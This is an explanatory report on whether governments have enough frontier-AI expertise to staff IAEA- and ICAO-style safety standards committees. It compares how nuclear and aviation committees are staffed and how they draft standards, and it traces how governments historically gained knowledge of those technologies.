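# Whether governments hold enough frontier AI expertise to staff expert standards committees

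## What is the question, and why is it being asked now?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. A single model can write software, answer medical questions and plan laboratory work without having been designed specifically for any of those jobs. A small number of companies, called developers, train these models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The frontier moves so fast that models at it one year were outdated and easy to get the next, according to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), an early survey of how states might govern the technology together. More recently, testers at Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading freely downloadable models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models that developers had released four to seven months earlier.

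A safety standard is a written rule for doing something dangerous safely, exact enough that an outsider can check whether someone followed it. "Test the model carefully" is too vague, but "Give outside testers thirty days with the model, and hold the release if it can do any of the following things" is close to exact enough. Standards for frontier AI could cover risk assessment before training or release, protection of a model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft, and monitoring after public release. Some standards carry legal force, and others matter only because a regulator or a customer insists on them.

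Nuclear power and civil aviation each have an international body that writes such rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, publishes safety standards for reactors, radioactive materials and waste, and sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material into weapons. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), in Montreal, sets common rules for airworthiness, pilot licensing and air traffic control, and audits how well each country oversees its own aviation. The IAEA and ICAO leave the licensing of reactors and aircraft to national regulators, the public authorities that license and inspect an industry in one country. Both bodies draft their safety rules through committees of experts nominated by states, and most of those experts are backed by a national regulator or a public technical body.

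An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, whatever its official name. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, announced the first one at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The idea came out of a Downing Street meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The British institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, has had three names: the US AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name follows the federal government's adoption of "super intelligence" as its term for AI, according to Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super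 intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026). An international network of these institutes dates from 2024. Its ten members include Japan, Kenya and the European Union but not China, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The institutes' main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do.

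### The proposal and the doubt

The proposal examined here is that a standing committee of specialists, nominated or approved by states, should draft and review the safety rules for frontier AI, as similar committees do for reactors and airliners. Developers could submit evidence and comments, and some of their staff might attend meetings, but they would not draft the rules.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes one version of the idea, an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set international standards, help states implement them and perhaps monitor compliance. Its precedents include the IAEA and ICAO. The paper leaves open whether governments would run it alone or with companies and civil society, and therefore who would staff it.

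Rules can also come from agreements that AI companies help negotiate. In early December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments on responsible development that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted the text and that negotiations took two months. The process was quick and secured the signatures of major firms, but a company that negotiates its own obligations has a reason to prefer ones it already meets. Andy Burnham, who became Britain's prime minister in July 2026, made the political argument in September that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*).

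A government can nominate an expert only if it has one, and most of the people who know frontier AI from the inside work for the developers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* names an "information asymmetry" between developers and governments as one reason AI law is hard to enforce. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* recommends that a separate scientific commission on AI include experts who work at the cutting edge of the technology, but that work happens mostly inside companies. The same paper compares the commission with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose experts are also nominated by states, and warns that AI has no research discipline as robust as climate science to shield its experts from political pressure.

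This doubt may be less serious than it seems. Aviation regulators do not design better airliners than Boeing does, and few people think this disqualifies them from writing rules about airliners. The answer depends largely on whether writing a good safety standard takes the same knowledge as building the product, or a smaller, different body of knowledge that public servants could learn and keep up to date.

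### Why it is pressing at the end of 2026

Until recently one could treat all this as a matter for the long run. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of parliament who question the prime minister, that nations must "draw a line in the sand" and keep humans in control of AI. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

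- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The third guardrail is the one that needs staff, because it requires independent experts, and the published wording does not settle who would employ them. Burnham drew on a letter from AISI warning that AI's abilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee them. He also acknowledged that the world could not wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

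The timetable is much shorter than that. AISI is to publish details of new international standards, for discussion, before the next G20 meeting in Miami. The first text discussed will therefore come from one country's institute. Burnham has also offered that institute's expertise to other countries, which suggests that he does not expect all of them to have their own.

The plan faces two complications. Krasodomski (2026) points out in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the United States and China on board. The government is also putting international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, despite pressure in parliament for stronger domestic oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If it keeps to that order, Britain will help write international rules before it has a dedicated AI law through which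 to apply them.

In July, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chair, had proposed a rather different plan. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called for a standards body that the United States would set up first and that could later seed shared international standards. Hassabis based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers under federal oversight. Developers would at first voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the situation looked serious enough.

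Hassabis says the body he proposes would need substantial funding, probably mostly from industry, to attract world-class people and pay for large-scale computing. It would write its first tests in consultation with the developers and only later build up the skill to write its own. Its board would have an independent majority and include winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), and he wanted the body running before the end of the year. This can fairly be read as a concession, from someone in a position to know, that a public body would start out without the knowledge to test frontier models by itself and would have to develop it with the companies' help and largely on their money.

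The US government had by then already acted without such a body. In June it froze Anthropic's most powerful models with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants an agency like the US Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. His proposal is closer to the nuclear and aviation pattern than Hassabis's plan is, because a state's delegates at ICAO tend to have a strong national regulator behind them.

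Support for more public testing capacity is wide, but the evidence comes from budgets, agreements between governments and interviews with chief executives, so it shows more about people in power than about anyone else. Britain's October budget gave AISI another £120 million after security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models put pressure on governments to act, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The same month, Britain and Canada agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations and to work together on technical standards, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Hassabis told Axios that the heads of the other leading developers agreed with him "at a high level", though that is his account of their views. Wanting governments to test more models also doesn't commit anyone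 to letting government nominees write the rules. Hassabis plainly wants more government testing, but his plan for writing the rules gives seats to industry.

### What would count as enough

"Enough expertise" is too vague to check, so it helps to split it into five tests.

1. Number: are there enough people? A few specialists can serve one committee for one country. International work eats up far more. 234 scientists from 66 states wrote the IPCC assessment that *International Institutions for Advanced AI* uses for comparison. And a government that lends its three best evaluators to a committee has three fewer at home.
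2. Depth: do they understand how these models work and fail? Take a model that scores badly on a test of hacking. A novice concludes that it can't hack. Someone with experience asks how hard the testers tried, because a model often shows its full ability only after work on the prompts, the tools or the training, which specialists call elicitation. A rule written by the novice would have a hole in it.
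3. Currency: how recently did they work with a leading model? Hassabis would refresh his body's tests every quarter to begin with. International standard-setting tends to run a good deal slower than that, and an expert's knowledge can go stale while the committee is still on its second draft.
4. Independence: who pays them, who used to, and who might hire them next? Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to ask how the government had assessed conflicts of interest before Matt Clifford kept the chair of ARIA, a public research funder, while taking a senior role at Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict would ever be too big to manage by having the person step out of the room. A standards committee would face that question about many of its best candidates.
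5. Access: can they examine the models themselves, and before release? AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on the developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, explain. In the United States, too, an executive order asks developers to submit new models for voluntary review, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

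Most of the difficulty is that these tests conflict. Hiring from a developer is the quickest way to gain deep and current expertise, but it sacrifices some independence. Relying on a company's goodwill for access does too, since an institute that embarrasses the company may wait longer for its next model. A government could probably do well on any two or three of the five tests if it ignored the others.

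How high the bar sits also depends on the job, and a standards system has three quite different ones.

Drafting is the hardest task. The drafters must decide what to measure, what result should trigger action, what the developer must do in response, and how to word the standard so that it still makes sense for next year's models. In Hassabis's scheme, for instance, drafters have to pick the benchmarks and scores that make a model "frontier-class", keep changing them, and eventually write tests that developers have never seen, so that no one can train a model to pass them. Drafting takes people who do well on all five tests, but not very many of them, and they need not come from every country. For urgent risks, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests that smaller groups of states with frontier developers or relevant expertise might have to go first.

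Judging a draft standard is easier than writing one. A delegate from a country without a developer has to notice when a threshold is set too high for any existing model to reach, or when a clause describes one company's current practice. Depth of expertise and independence matter most for this work. Delegates can often do it without access to the models, provided that someone trustworthy has access and shows them the results. But every participating state needs at least one or two people who can judge drafts, or it will have to rely on others' judgment of the standards it signs.

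Applying a standard at home takes the least original work and the most people. An official has to decide whether a particular model, on a particular date, meets the agreed text. International standards exist partly so that each country doesn't have to work out the rules for itself. Many countries apply ICAO's aviation rules well without an engineer who could design a jet engine, but they do have inspectors with the legal right to enter hangars.

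## Who sits on the IAEA's and ICAO's committees, and who stands behind them?

The IAEA divides its safety work among five standing committees, which cover nuclear installations, radiation, transport, waste, and emergency preparedness. A Commission on Safety Standards sits above them. According to the IAEA, the standards have three levels, with a single document of Safety Fundamentals at the top, then fourteen sets of Safety Requirements, then a much longer series of Safety Guides on how to meet the requirements.

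Member states choose their own representatives on the IAEA's safety standards committees, with little screening by the agency. Under the *Terms of Reference of the Safety Standards Committees*, the agency invites states at the start of each term to nominate a senior representative for each of the five committees, with optional alternates. The Deputy Director General who heads the nuclear safety department then appoints them. The terms mention no interview or minimum qualification, so the quality of a committee depends almost entirely on the people governments have available. A government that can't spare anyone to travel may name a corresponding member, who receives the papers and can comment in writing.

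Membership doesn't take much time. Each committee normally meets twice a year, for up to five working days each time, and members also have reading to do. The nominating state normally pays the member's costs. Members present "a national view", which they should already have worked out with interested parties at home.

Membership of the commission is more restricted. The IAEA's *Terms of Reference Commission on Safety Standards* reserves it for senior officials of national regulators with recognised expertise. The Director General appoints members for four years, taking regional balance into account, and each may bring one technical adviser. The commission settles disputes referred by the committees, endorses the Fundamentals and Requirements before the agency's Board of Governors approves them, and decides whether a Guide is fit to issue. A state that filled every place open to it, including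 alternates and the adviser, would need a dozen people.

### Who the members work for

Much of the nuclear model's appeal for AI is that delegates have a regulator behind them, but only the commission's rules require this. The rules for the five committees call for "senior representatives" in the field and don't specify an employer, so regulators back those delegates only by custom. Under those rules, a state could nominate an engineer who works for a reactor operator.

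The published committee lists give each member's state and name but not their employer, so they can't show how many members come from regulators, technical support organisations (bodies that do technical analysis for a regulator without being the regulator), ministries, operators or industry. They do show roughly how many states are represented. The IAEA (2025) list for the transport committee, as of 4 November 2025, has 64 entries, including corresponding members, who are marked with an asterisk. The agency has about 180 member states, so well over half have nobody on this committee, not even a corresponding member to receive its papers.

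Thirteen outside organisations attend the same committee as observers. Six are intergovernmental, such as the European Commission and the International Maritime Organization. Five are industry associations, among them the World Nuclear Association and the airlines' association IATA. The other two are the airline pilots' federation and the International Organization for Standardization. Industry therefore attends under its own name only as an observer.

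The link to regulators is easier to see at the commission. The IAEA's *CSS Membership* for 2020 to 2023 lists members from about two dozen states, several of whom ran their country's regulator: Rumina Velshi of Canada, who chaired the commission, Marta Žiaková of Slovakia, Faizan Mansoor of Pakistan and Khammar Mrabit of Morocco. Even with job titles, it would be hard to separate regulators from ministry officials. In Germany, the federal environment ministry supervises nuclear safety while the regional governments issue the licences, so a German official can belong to both a ministry and the regulatory system.

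### How a nuclear standard takes shape

The IAEA's *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020) is a manual that divides the making of a standard into fourteen steps. For the first eleven, which take a draft as far as its final committee review, the minimum times are as follows (some steps combined):

| Stage | Who does the work | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| Write the outline and check it internally | IAEA staff | 1.5 months |
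| Review the outline | The committees | 3 months |
| Approve the outline | The commission | 2.5 months |
| Write the draft | An IAEA technical officer with outside experts | 2 to 12 months |
| Check the draft internally | IAEA staff | 1 month |
| Review the draft | The committees | 3 months |
| Collect governments' comments | Member states | 5 to 7 months |
| Revise the draft and check it again | IAEA staff | 3 months |
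| Review the revised draft | The committees | 2 months |

An IAEA technical officer writes the first draft of a standard with outside experts, whom the officer proposes and the department's directors approve. Committee members can suggest experts. The committee decides whether the standard is needed, whether the draft is good enough to show to governments, and whether the revision has dealt fairly with their comments. For AI, this arrangement is more encouraging than one in which national experts write the rules together, since most of the seats involve only the easier job of judging a draft.

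It is slow, though. The minimum times add up to between 23 and 35 months, and the editing, the commission's endorsement and (for Requirements) the Board's approval come after that. The revision of the agency's guide on licensing nuclear installations (DS539), which began in 2022, took longer. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2022), which outlines the revision, assigned the text to all five safety committees and the committee on nuclear security. Its second version is dated 27 May 2022. Governments had until 25 May 2025 to comment on the resulting draft, according to *Drafts Safety Standards posted for official comment by Member States*, a notice from the World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI) to its member companies.

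The agency needed three years to get from an outline to the end of the comment period, with the revision and a second round of reviews still to come. This was an easy subject, because the existing 2010 guide still worked, according to the outline. An AI standard begun on the same day would have started six months before ChatGPT's public release.

The IAEA is aware of the problem, and its *Long term plan for the safety standards* calls for a review of the preparation process. The plan also suggests other kinds of publication, such as the agency's Safety Reports, for emerging technologies, which implies that the full consensus process suits mature technology best. Much of the delay is waiting, however, because committees meet only twice a year and papers go out two months before each meeting. Monthly online meetings could cut much of that wait without requiring more capable members.

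### The aviation route

ICAO's main technical body, the Air Navigation Commission, recommends standards to the ICAO Council, the governing body that adopts them. The Commission has handled 17 of the 19 annexes to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO. According to ICAO, the 19 annexes together now contain more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices.

The convention requires only that commissioners have "suitable qualifications and experience in the science and practice of aeronautics", and it doesn't mention an employer either. States nominate candidates and the Council appoints them for three years. According to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission*, commissioners act independently and do not represent the state that nominated them. Members of the IAEA committees, by contrast, formally represent their countries. The difference is probably smaller in practice, since a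 commissioner who wants another term needs a government to nominate him or her again.

On 1 October 2026 the commission had nineteen members. Seventeen states had each nominated one, eight European states, from Portugal to Croatia, had jointly nominated another, and seven Nordic and Baltic states had jointly nominated the last. So 32 of ICAO's 193 states had nominated a sitting member, and two of those 32, Côte d'Ivoire and Uganda, are in Africa. The joint seats are a useful precedent because seven countries that might each struggle to release a first-rate specialist for years can share the cost of one, provided they trust each other's choice.

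Enlarging the commission has been much harder than writing standards. In October 2016, states signed a protocol to add two members. It needed 128 ratifications, and Ecuador supplied the last one on 12 June 2026, as ICAO announced that week. A companion protocol enlarged the Council from 36 states to 40, and in November Ethiopia, Türkiye, Oman and Indonesia won the new seats, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* (2026). On 1 October, the Council had still not filled the commission's two extra places. The founders of an AI committee would do well to keep its size out of the treaty.

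ICAO also takes up far more of its commissioners' time. The commission typically holds three nine-week sessions a year, each including a three-week recess, so commissioners work in session for about eighteen weeks, compared with two at the IAEA. For a government, this is closer to a foreign posting than to a committee seat. China's commissioner, Junrong Liang, joined in September 2018 after several posts in a regional air traffic management bureau of China's civil aviation administration, including director for safety management, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. He became the commission's president in January 2024 and was still a member in October 2026. Aviation changes slowly enough for such long service to be an asset. An AI specialist who stopped hands-on testing in 2018 would have missed nearly everything that a frontier standard has to cover.

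Panels below the commission do the detailed work. The commission gives each panel specific tasks in one discipline, such as the design and operation of airports. ICAO's *ANC Technical Panels* says that each panel's members elect their own chair and ICAO's staff provide a secretary. *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels*, from the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations (IFATCA), describes what happens to proposals next. There is a preliminary review, mostly of material from the panels, then a letter asking for comments from all states and from international organisations, and then a final review that considers the replies. After that the Council decides. Proposals usually take about two years to be adopted, though urgent business can go faster.

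ICAO's route is quicker than the IAEA's, and the eighteen weeks in session must be part of the reason. An aviation standard also passes through two layers of specialists before the Council sees it, and a state can place an expert on a panel without having a commissioner.

### What a delegate can draw on

The IAEA's *Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety* starts from the principle that a national nuclear regulator should be independent, "fully resourced and technically competent". Some countries come close to this standard. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had roughly 2,800 staff at the start of 2025, and France's nuclear authority, the ASNR, has about 2,000. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration's aircraft certification service, which approves new designs, employs well over a thousand people but still leaves much of the detailed checking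 to the manufacturers' own engineers.

These numbers can fall quickly. In May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to reorganise and cut staff, though he allowed the teams that license new reactors to grow, and nearly 200 people had reportedly left by that summer. Cuts like these don't show up on a committee's membership list, because the American delegate still attends meetings in Vienna but has fewer colleagues to consult beforehand.

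Nuclear regulators also get some of their expertise from separate organisations, so "deep in-house staff" is only partly accurate. Until the end of 2024 the French regulator, then called the ASN, had around 500 people. Most of the country's safety analysts, along with its researchers, worked for a separate public institute, the IRSN, which had around 1,700. The government merged the two in January 2025 (not all of the institute's staff moved across), which is why the French figure now looks so large. Japan had already folded its technical support organisation into its regulator in 2014. Belgium's regulator has a technical subsidiary, Bel V. The German environment ministry turns to GRS, a non-profit company owned partly by the federal government and partly by the technical inspection associations. Even the NRC, with its thousands of staff, pays the US national laboratories for a good deal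 of research.

The lesson for AI is that a government needs experts it can consult who are not paid by the company under review, but they do not all have to work in one licensing agency. AI safety institutes already resemble this kind of outside expert body. Britain's AISI does much of what GRS does, except that it has no regulator to support.

Many states have neither a large regulator nor a technical support organisation. Only about thirty countries run nuclear power plants. Elsewhere, the official who handles IAEA papers may spend most of the week on hospital X-ray machines and industrial radiation sources, which helps with the radiation committee's work but little with reactor licensing. ICAO's audits have long found states that are short of qualified inspectors. Such states can still apply the finished rules, and the comment period lets them object to anything they can't carry out. The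 system works as long as a core of perhaps twenty or thirty well-staffed countries reviews the drafts closely.

### From a draft clause to a national position

The NRC told the heads of an American committee that writes standards for probabilistic risk assessment, the practice of estimating how likely each chain of failures is, that its employees can serve on the committee's working groups and contribute what they know. The letter explained that only a designated representative, or that person's alternate, can convey the agency's official position. This arrangement gives the committee access to several NRC experts and helps keep their opinions from being mistaken for agency policy.

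Sometimes the position is set out in a legal act. On 17 March 2026 the EU's governments, on a proposal from the European Commission, adopted the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/714* (2026). It set the EU's position at the ICAO Council on an amendment to Annex 13, which covers accident investigation. By the time a delegate arrives with a text like that, the technical argument at home is over, and anyone who wanted to influence it had to do so months before.

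Countries usually form their positions on nuclear standards more informally, and the licensing guide DS539 is a good example. Suppose its draft said that the regulator should approve the design of all safety systems before the operator pours concrete for the reactor building. Suppose also that a country with two old reactors wants to buy small factory-built ones. The clause and the country are invented, but the procedure is the IAEA's.

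The IAEA sends the government a diplomatic note with a comment form, and the staff member who coordinates the committee emails the country's representative, a licensing manager at the national regulator. The government has 120 days to comment. The representative sends the clause to the regulator's lawyers, who reply that national law already allows construction permits in stages. She also sends it to the operator, which has heard about the draft from its trade association and has an answer ready. The operator writes that the clause would delay the project by eighteen months because the factory finishes some of the designs late.

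Then she asks the technical support organisation whether the delay is necessary. Its engineers go through the safety systems one by one. They say the order doesn't matter for most of them, because workers can still reach the equipment after the building is up. It matters a great deal for pipes and cable ducts that run through the concrete, since correcting a mistake would mean breaking open the wall. So the operator is right that the delay is unnecessary for most systems, but wrong to propose deleting the clause.

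The representative writes a single comment for her country. She proposes, with a brief reason, that the regulator should approve the design of any safety system that the concrete will make inaccessible before the concrete is poured. Under the manual, each state should consult its own interested parties and submit one synthesis of their views, holding nothing back for later. The technical officer in Vienna enters her comment in a table with everyone else's and records how he dealt with it. If the operator's trade association, as an observer, has submitted a conflicting comment, the state's comment takes precedence.

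The committee gets the revised draft and the table two months before its next meeting. At this stage members should comment only on how the agency has handled the earlier comments, so a flaw that nobody noticed in the first 120 days will probably remain in the published guide. If the officer has rejected her wording, she can argue for it at the meeting, and the engineers' list of pipes and ducts will help her make the case.

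Perhaps ten people in the home country have worked on the clause, and one of them travels to the committee meeting. The technical support organisation contributed only a few days of work, but without them the representative would have had only the operator's estimate of an eighteen-month delay, and no way to check whether the clause was worth it.

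## Why did governments know nuclear and aviation technology from the inside, and not frontier AI?

In the older nuclear countries, engineers like those who advised the invented delegate learned on state-owned reactors, or were trained by people who had. Governments acquired this knowledge to build bombs, submarines and warplanes, and the civil regulators that came later inherited the people and the laboratories. Frontier AI was developed inside companies, and governments became involved late, with only the access the companies gave them.

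### Reactors

The US government owned nuclear technology before there was a nuclear industry to regulate. The Manhattan Project, the army's wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, turned laboratory physics into working plants in three years. In 1946 Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to take over the plants. Under the new law, the government had to own every reactor and the commission controlled all the technical information (Buck 1983, *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*).

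The commission kept the army's practice of paying private corporations to run the plants and laboratories, so many of the operators worked for companies. But the government owned the plants, chose the experiments and had a right to every result. An AI safety institute has far less control and access when a developer lets it test a model.

The AEC turned wartime sites into permanent national laboratories. Argonne, near Chicago, became the centre for reactor development, and in December 1951 its engineers generated a small amount of electricity from an experimental reactor in Idaho. Meanwhile, Admiral Hyman Rickover's naval programme was developing a reactor for submarines. The country's first full-scale nuclear power station, finished at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in late 1957, used the submarine technology. Most American power reactors today are of the same basic type.

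In 1954 Congress let companies own reactors and told the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it. The AEC set up a regulatory staff, which soon had rules on radiation protection, the handling of nuclear fuel and the qualifications of reactor operators. But *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (Walker, 2000) describes many unknowns, such as how radiation changes the materials in a reactor and how long steel lasts under stress there. The technology was too new for universal standards on every part of a reactor, so the staff judged applications one at a time, with a second opinion from a panel of part-time outside experts. Since the AEC couldn't write a complete rulebook even after eight years of owning reactors, the first AI committee shouldn't be expected to write one either.

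Ownership also had a drawback. In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build an advanced reactor within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The outside experts reported that there was too little information to be sure it could run there safely. The AEC's commissioners granted the construction permit anyway. Walker, the regulator's own historian, treats the case as early evidence that the AEC's wish to promote nuclear power could bias its judgment on safety. By the five tests, the AEC had depth and access but too little independence.

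The AEC's knowledge also went out of date, even though the agency had paid for the first reactors and reactors change slowly compared with AI. In the late 1960s utilities ordered reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts when nobody had operated one much above 200. The AEC had paid for hundreds of small safety experiments, but they offered little guidance on the accident that worried its experts most, a loss of cooling water that melts the core of a very large reactor. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent while its caseload grew by about 600 per cent, and the average wait for a construction permit went from about a year to more than eighteen months.

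Congress eventually split the AEC, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started with experienced staff. According to Buck, it opened on 19 January 1975 with 1,970 people from the AEC's regulatory side, while 6,320 others went to a separate research agency. The Department of Energy later absorbed the research agency, and in the early 1980s both the department and the NRC survived attempts to dismantle them (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). France followed a similar path. The safety institute that recently merged into its regulator began as a branch of the state's atomic energy commission.

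Most countries never had a bomb programme and learned about nuclear technology second-hand. This worked better than one might expect, largely because those who had the knowledge chose to share it. By 1955 the US Atomic Energy Commission had declassified most of its reactor literature. The United States also signed agreements to give friendly governments research reactors, fuel, technical information and training for their scientists. That year, more than 1,400 scientists from 73 countries attended a United Nations conference on peaceful nuclear energy in Geneva. A country like Belgium could then run a small reactor for a decade before it had to license a large one.

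Radiation limits suggest that a state can have good rules for a technology without owning it. In 1934 an American committee of professional societies and X-ray equipment manufacturers, which had no legal authority, recommended the country's first numerical limit on radiation exposure. Its successor tightened the limits as evidence came in, and the Atomic Energy Commission wrote them into its regulations, which took effect in 1957. The committee could set these limits because much of the evidence came from hospitals and injured X-ray workers, so no single company could keep it secret.

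### Aircraft

Governments learned about aviation mainly as customers and researchers. The US Army bought its first aeroplane from the Wright brothers in 1909. During the First World War the US Navy opened its own aircraft factory in Philadelphia, partly to learn what aeroplanes should cost so that private manufacturers could not overcharge it.

Europe invested in aeronautics before the First World War, and the United States fell behind. In 1915 Congress added a clause to a naval spending bill that created the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) to "supervise and direct the scientific study of the problems of flight". It began with twelve unpaid members, mostly from the armed forces, government agencies and research universities, and its founders copied a British committee of 1909, according to SpaceNews. The part-time committee quickly became a research institution with its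 own engineers and test facilities, according to NASA's *The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics*.

NACA's engineers tested families of wing shapes in wind tunnels and published the results in a catalogue, which aircraft companies used to choose their wings. A government engineer who questioned a manufacturer's wing might well have tested the shape it was based on. Nothing quite like this exists in frontier AI, where government testers receive a finished model and try to work out what it can do.

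Regulation came eleven years after NACA, when the Air Commerce Act of 1926 put the Commerce Department in charge of licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents, according to the FAA's account of its origins. These investigations taught governments things that research could not, because public investigators have the right to take wreckage away as evidence.

In 1954 two British Comets, the first jet airliners in service, broke up over the Mediterranean within three months of each other. The manufacturer, de Havilland, had already tested a section of the cabin through some 16,000 simulated flights without a failure. Engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the state's research centre at Farnborough, put a whole fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure until the cabin split, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. The cause was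 metal fatigue. De Havilland's test had misled the company because its engineers had earlier over-pressurised the same section, which strengthened the metal where cracks would have started.

De Havilland knew the Comet better than the government investigators at Farnborough did, but they were able to find a mistake that the company could not see because they had the wreckage, a water tank for testing the fuselage, metals experts and less to lose from the answer. This is probably the most useful precedent in this history for a government that will never build a frontier model.

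### Frontier AI

Public money did pay for much of the early research in AI. The US Navy's research office funded the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, in the 1950s. Public grants in Canada helped Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto keep working on neural networks when they were out of fashion. In 2012 that group won an image-recognition contest with a network that a student had trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Google bought the team's small company the following year.

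The state stayed out of the next stage, large-scale AI training, because companies could do it without government help. In 1943, only a government would have paid for uranium plants, and secrecy kept companies out. AI companies could buy the chips, already owned the data centres, could collect text from the web, and expected to make money. By 2024, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), frontier training was out of reach for any academic group and almost any company in the world.

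Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, lists 95 notable models for 2025, of which companies made 87. Universities made one by themselves and five with companies, and other kinds of organisation made the remaining two. OpenAI made 19. The United States had 50 of the models, China had 30, and Britain, France and Canada had one each. The list comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose staff choose the models by hand, so it is not a complete count, but a different selection would hardly put companies in the minority.

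Governments have put far less money into AI than private investors have. The US government awarded about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026). Private investment in American AI was $285.9 billion in 2025 alone, about fourteen times as much. The comparison is rough because the private figure covers every sort of AI company, most of which train nothing near the frontier, while the public one covers only contracts and grants. European governments awarded about $3.7 billion in contracts over the same twelve years, including $1.6 billion from Britain.

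New experts mostly do not go to work for the state. Stanford HAI's *Education* (2026) uses an annual survey of North American computing departments to track where people with new AI doctorates from the United States and Canada find jobs:

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 195 | 84 | 2 |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 |

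Nine people in a year would not fill one country's IAEA committee seats. Industry's share of those who took jobs in these three sectors did fall, from 77 per cent in 2022 to 65 per cent in 2024, but universities took nearly all of the growth. The survey counts only the first jobs of people with doctorates, while governments can also hire people in mid-career, and many good AI engineers have no doctorate. The table does rule out a slow build-up like nuclear power's, in which the state was the obvious employer or funder of young specialists.

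Legislators increasingly learn about AI from the companies that sell it. According to Stanford HAI, industry supplied 13 per cent of the witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2017. By 2025 its share had risen to 37 per cent of 102 witnesses, the largest of any group, while academia's had fallen to 15 per cent.

### What people learn by running the thing

A person who has operated a complicated machine knows things that its documents leave out. A reactor operator knows which gauge sticks in cold weather. Someone who has trained a large model has seen a promising result turn out to be a bug in the test, and remembers the fixes that failed before the one in the published report. Companies rarely write up these failures, so an outsider who reads only the report can understand what the developer did and still not know what else to ask.

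The state needs only enough such people that an official has a colleague who can tell when a company's claim sounds wrong. In 1955 the AEC's regulatory staff worked for the agency that owned the experimental reactors and paid the contractors who ran them, so what the operators learned belonged to the AEC. A British or American official reading an AI developer's safety report today has no such right to what the developer learns, and most of the colleagues who could judge the report learned their trade at a developer.

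No government is publicly known to have trained a frontier model. The United Arab Emirates probably came closest in 2023, when a state research institute in Abu Dhabi released the Falcon models. They were among the best models anyone could download for free at the time, but well behind OpenAI's.

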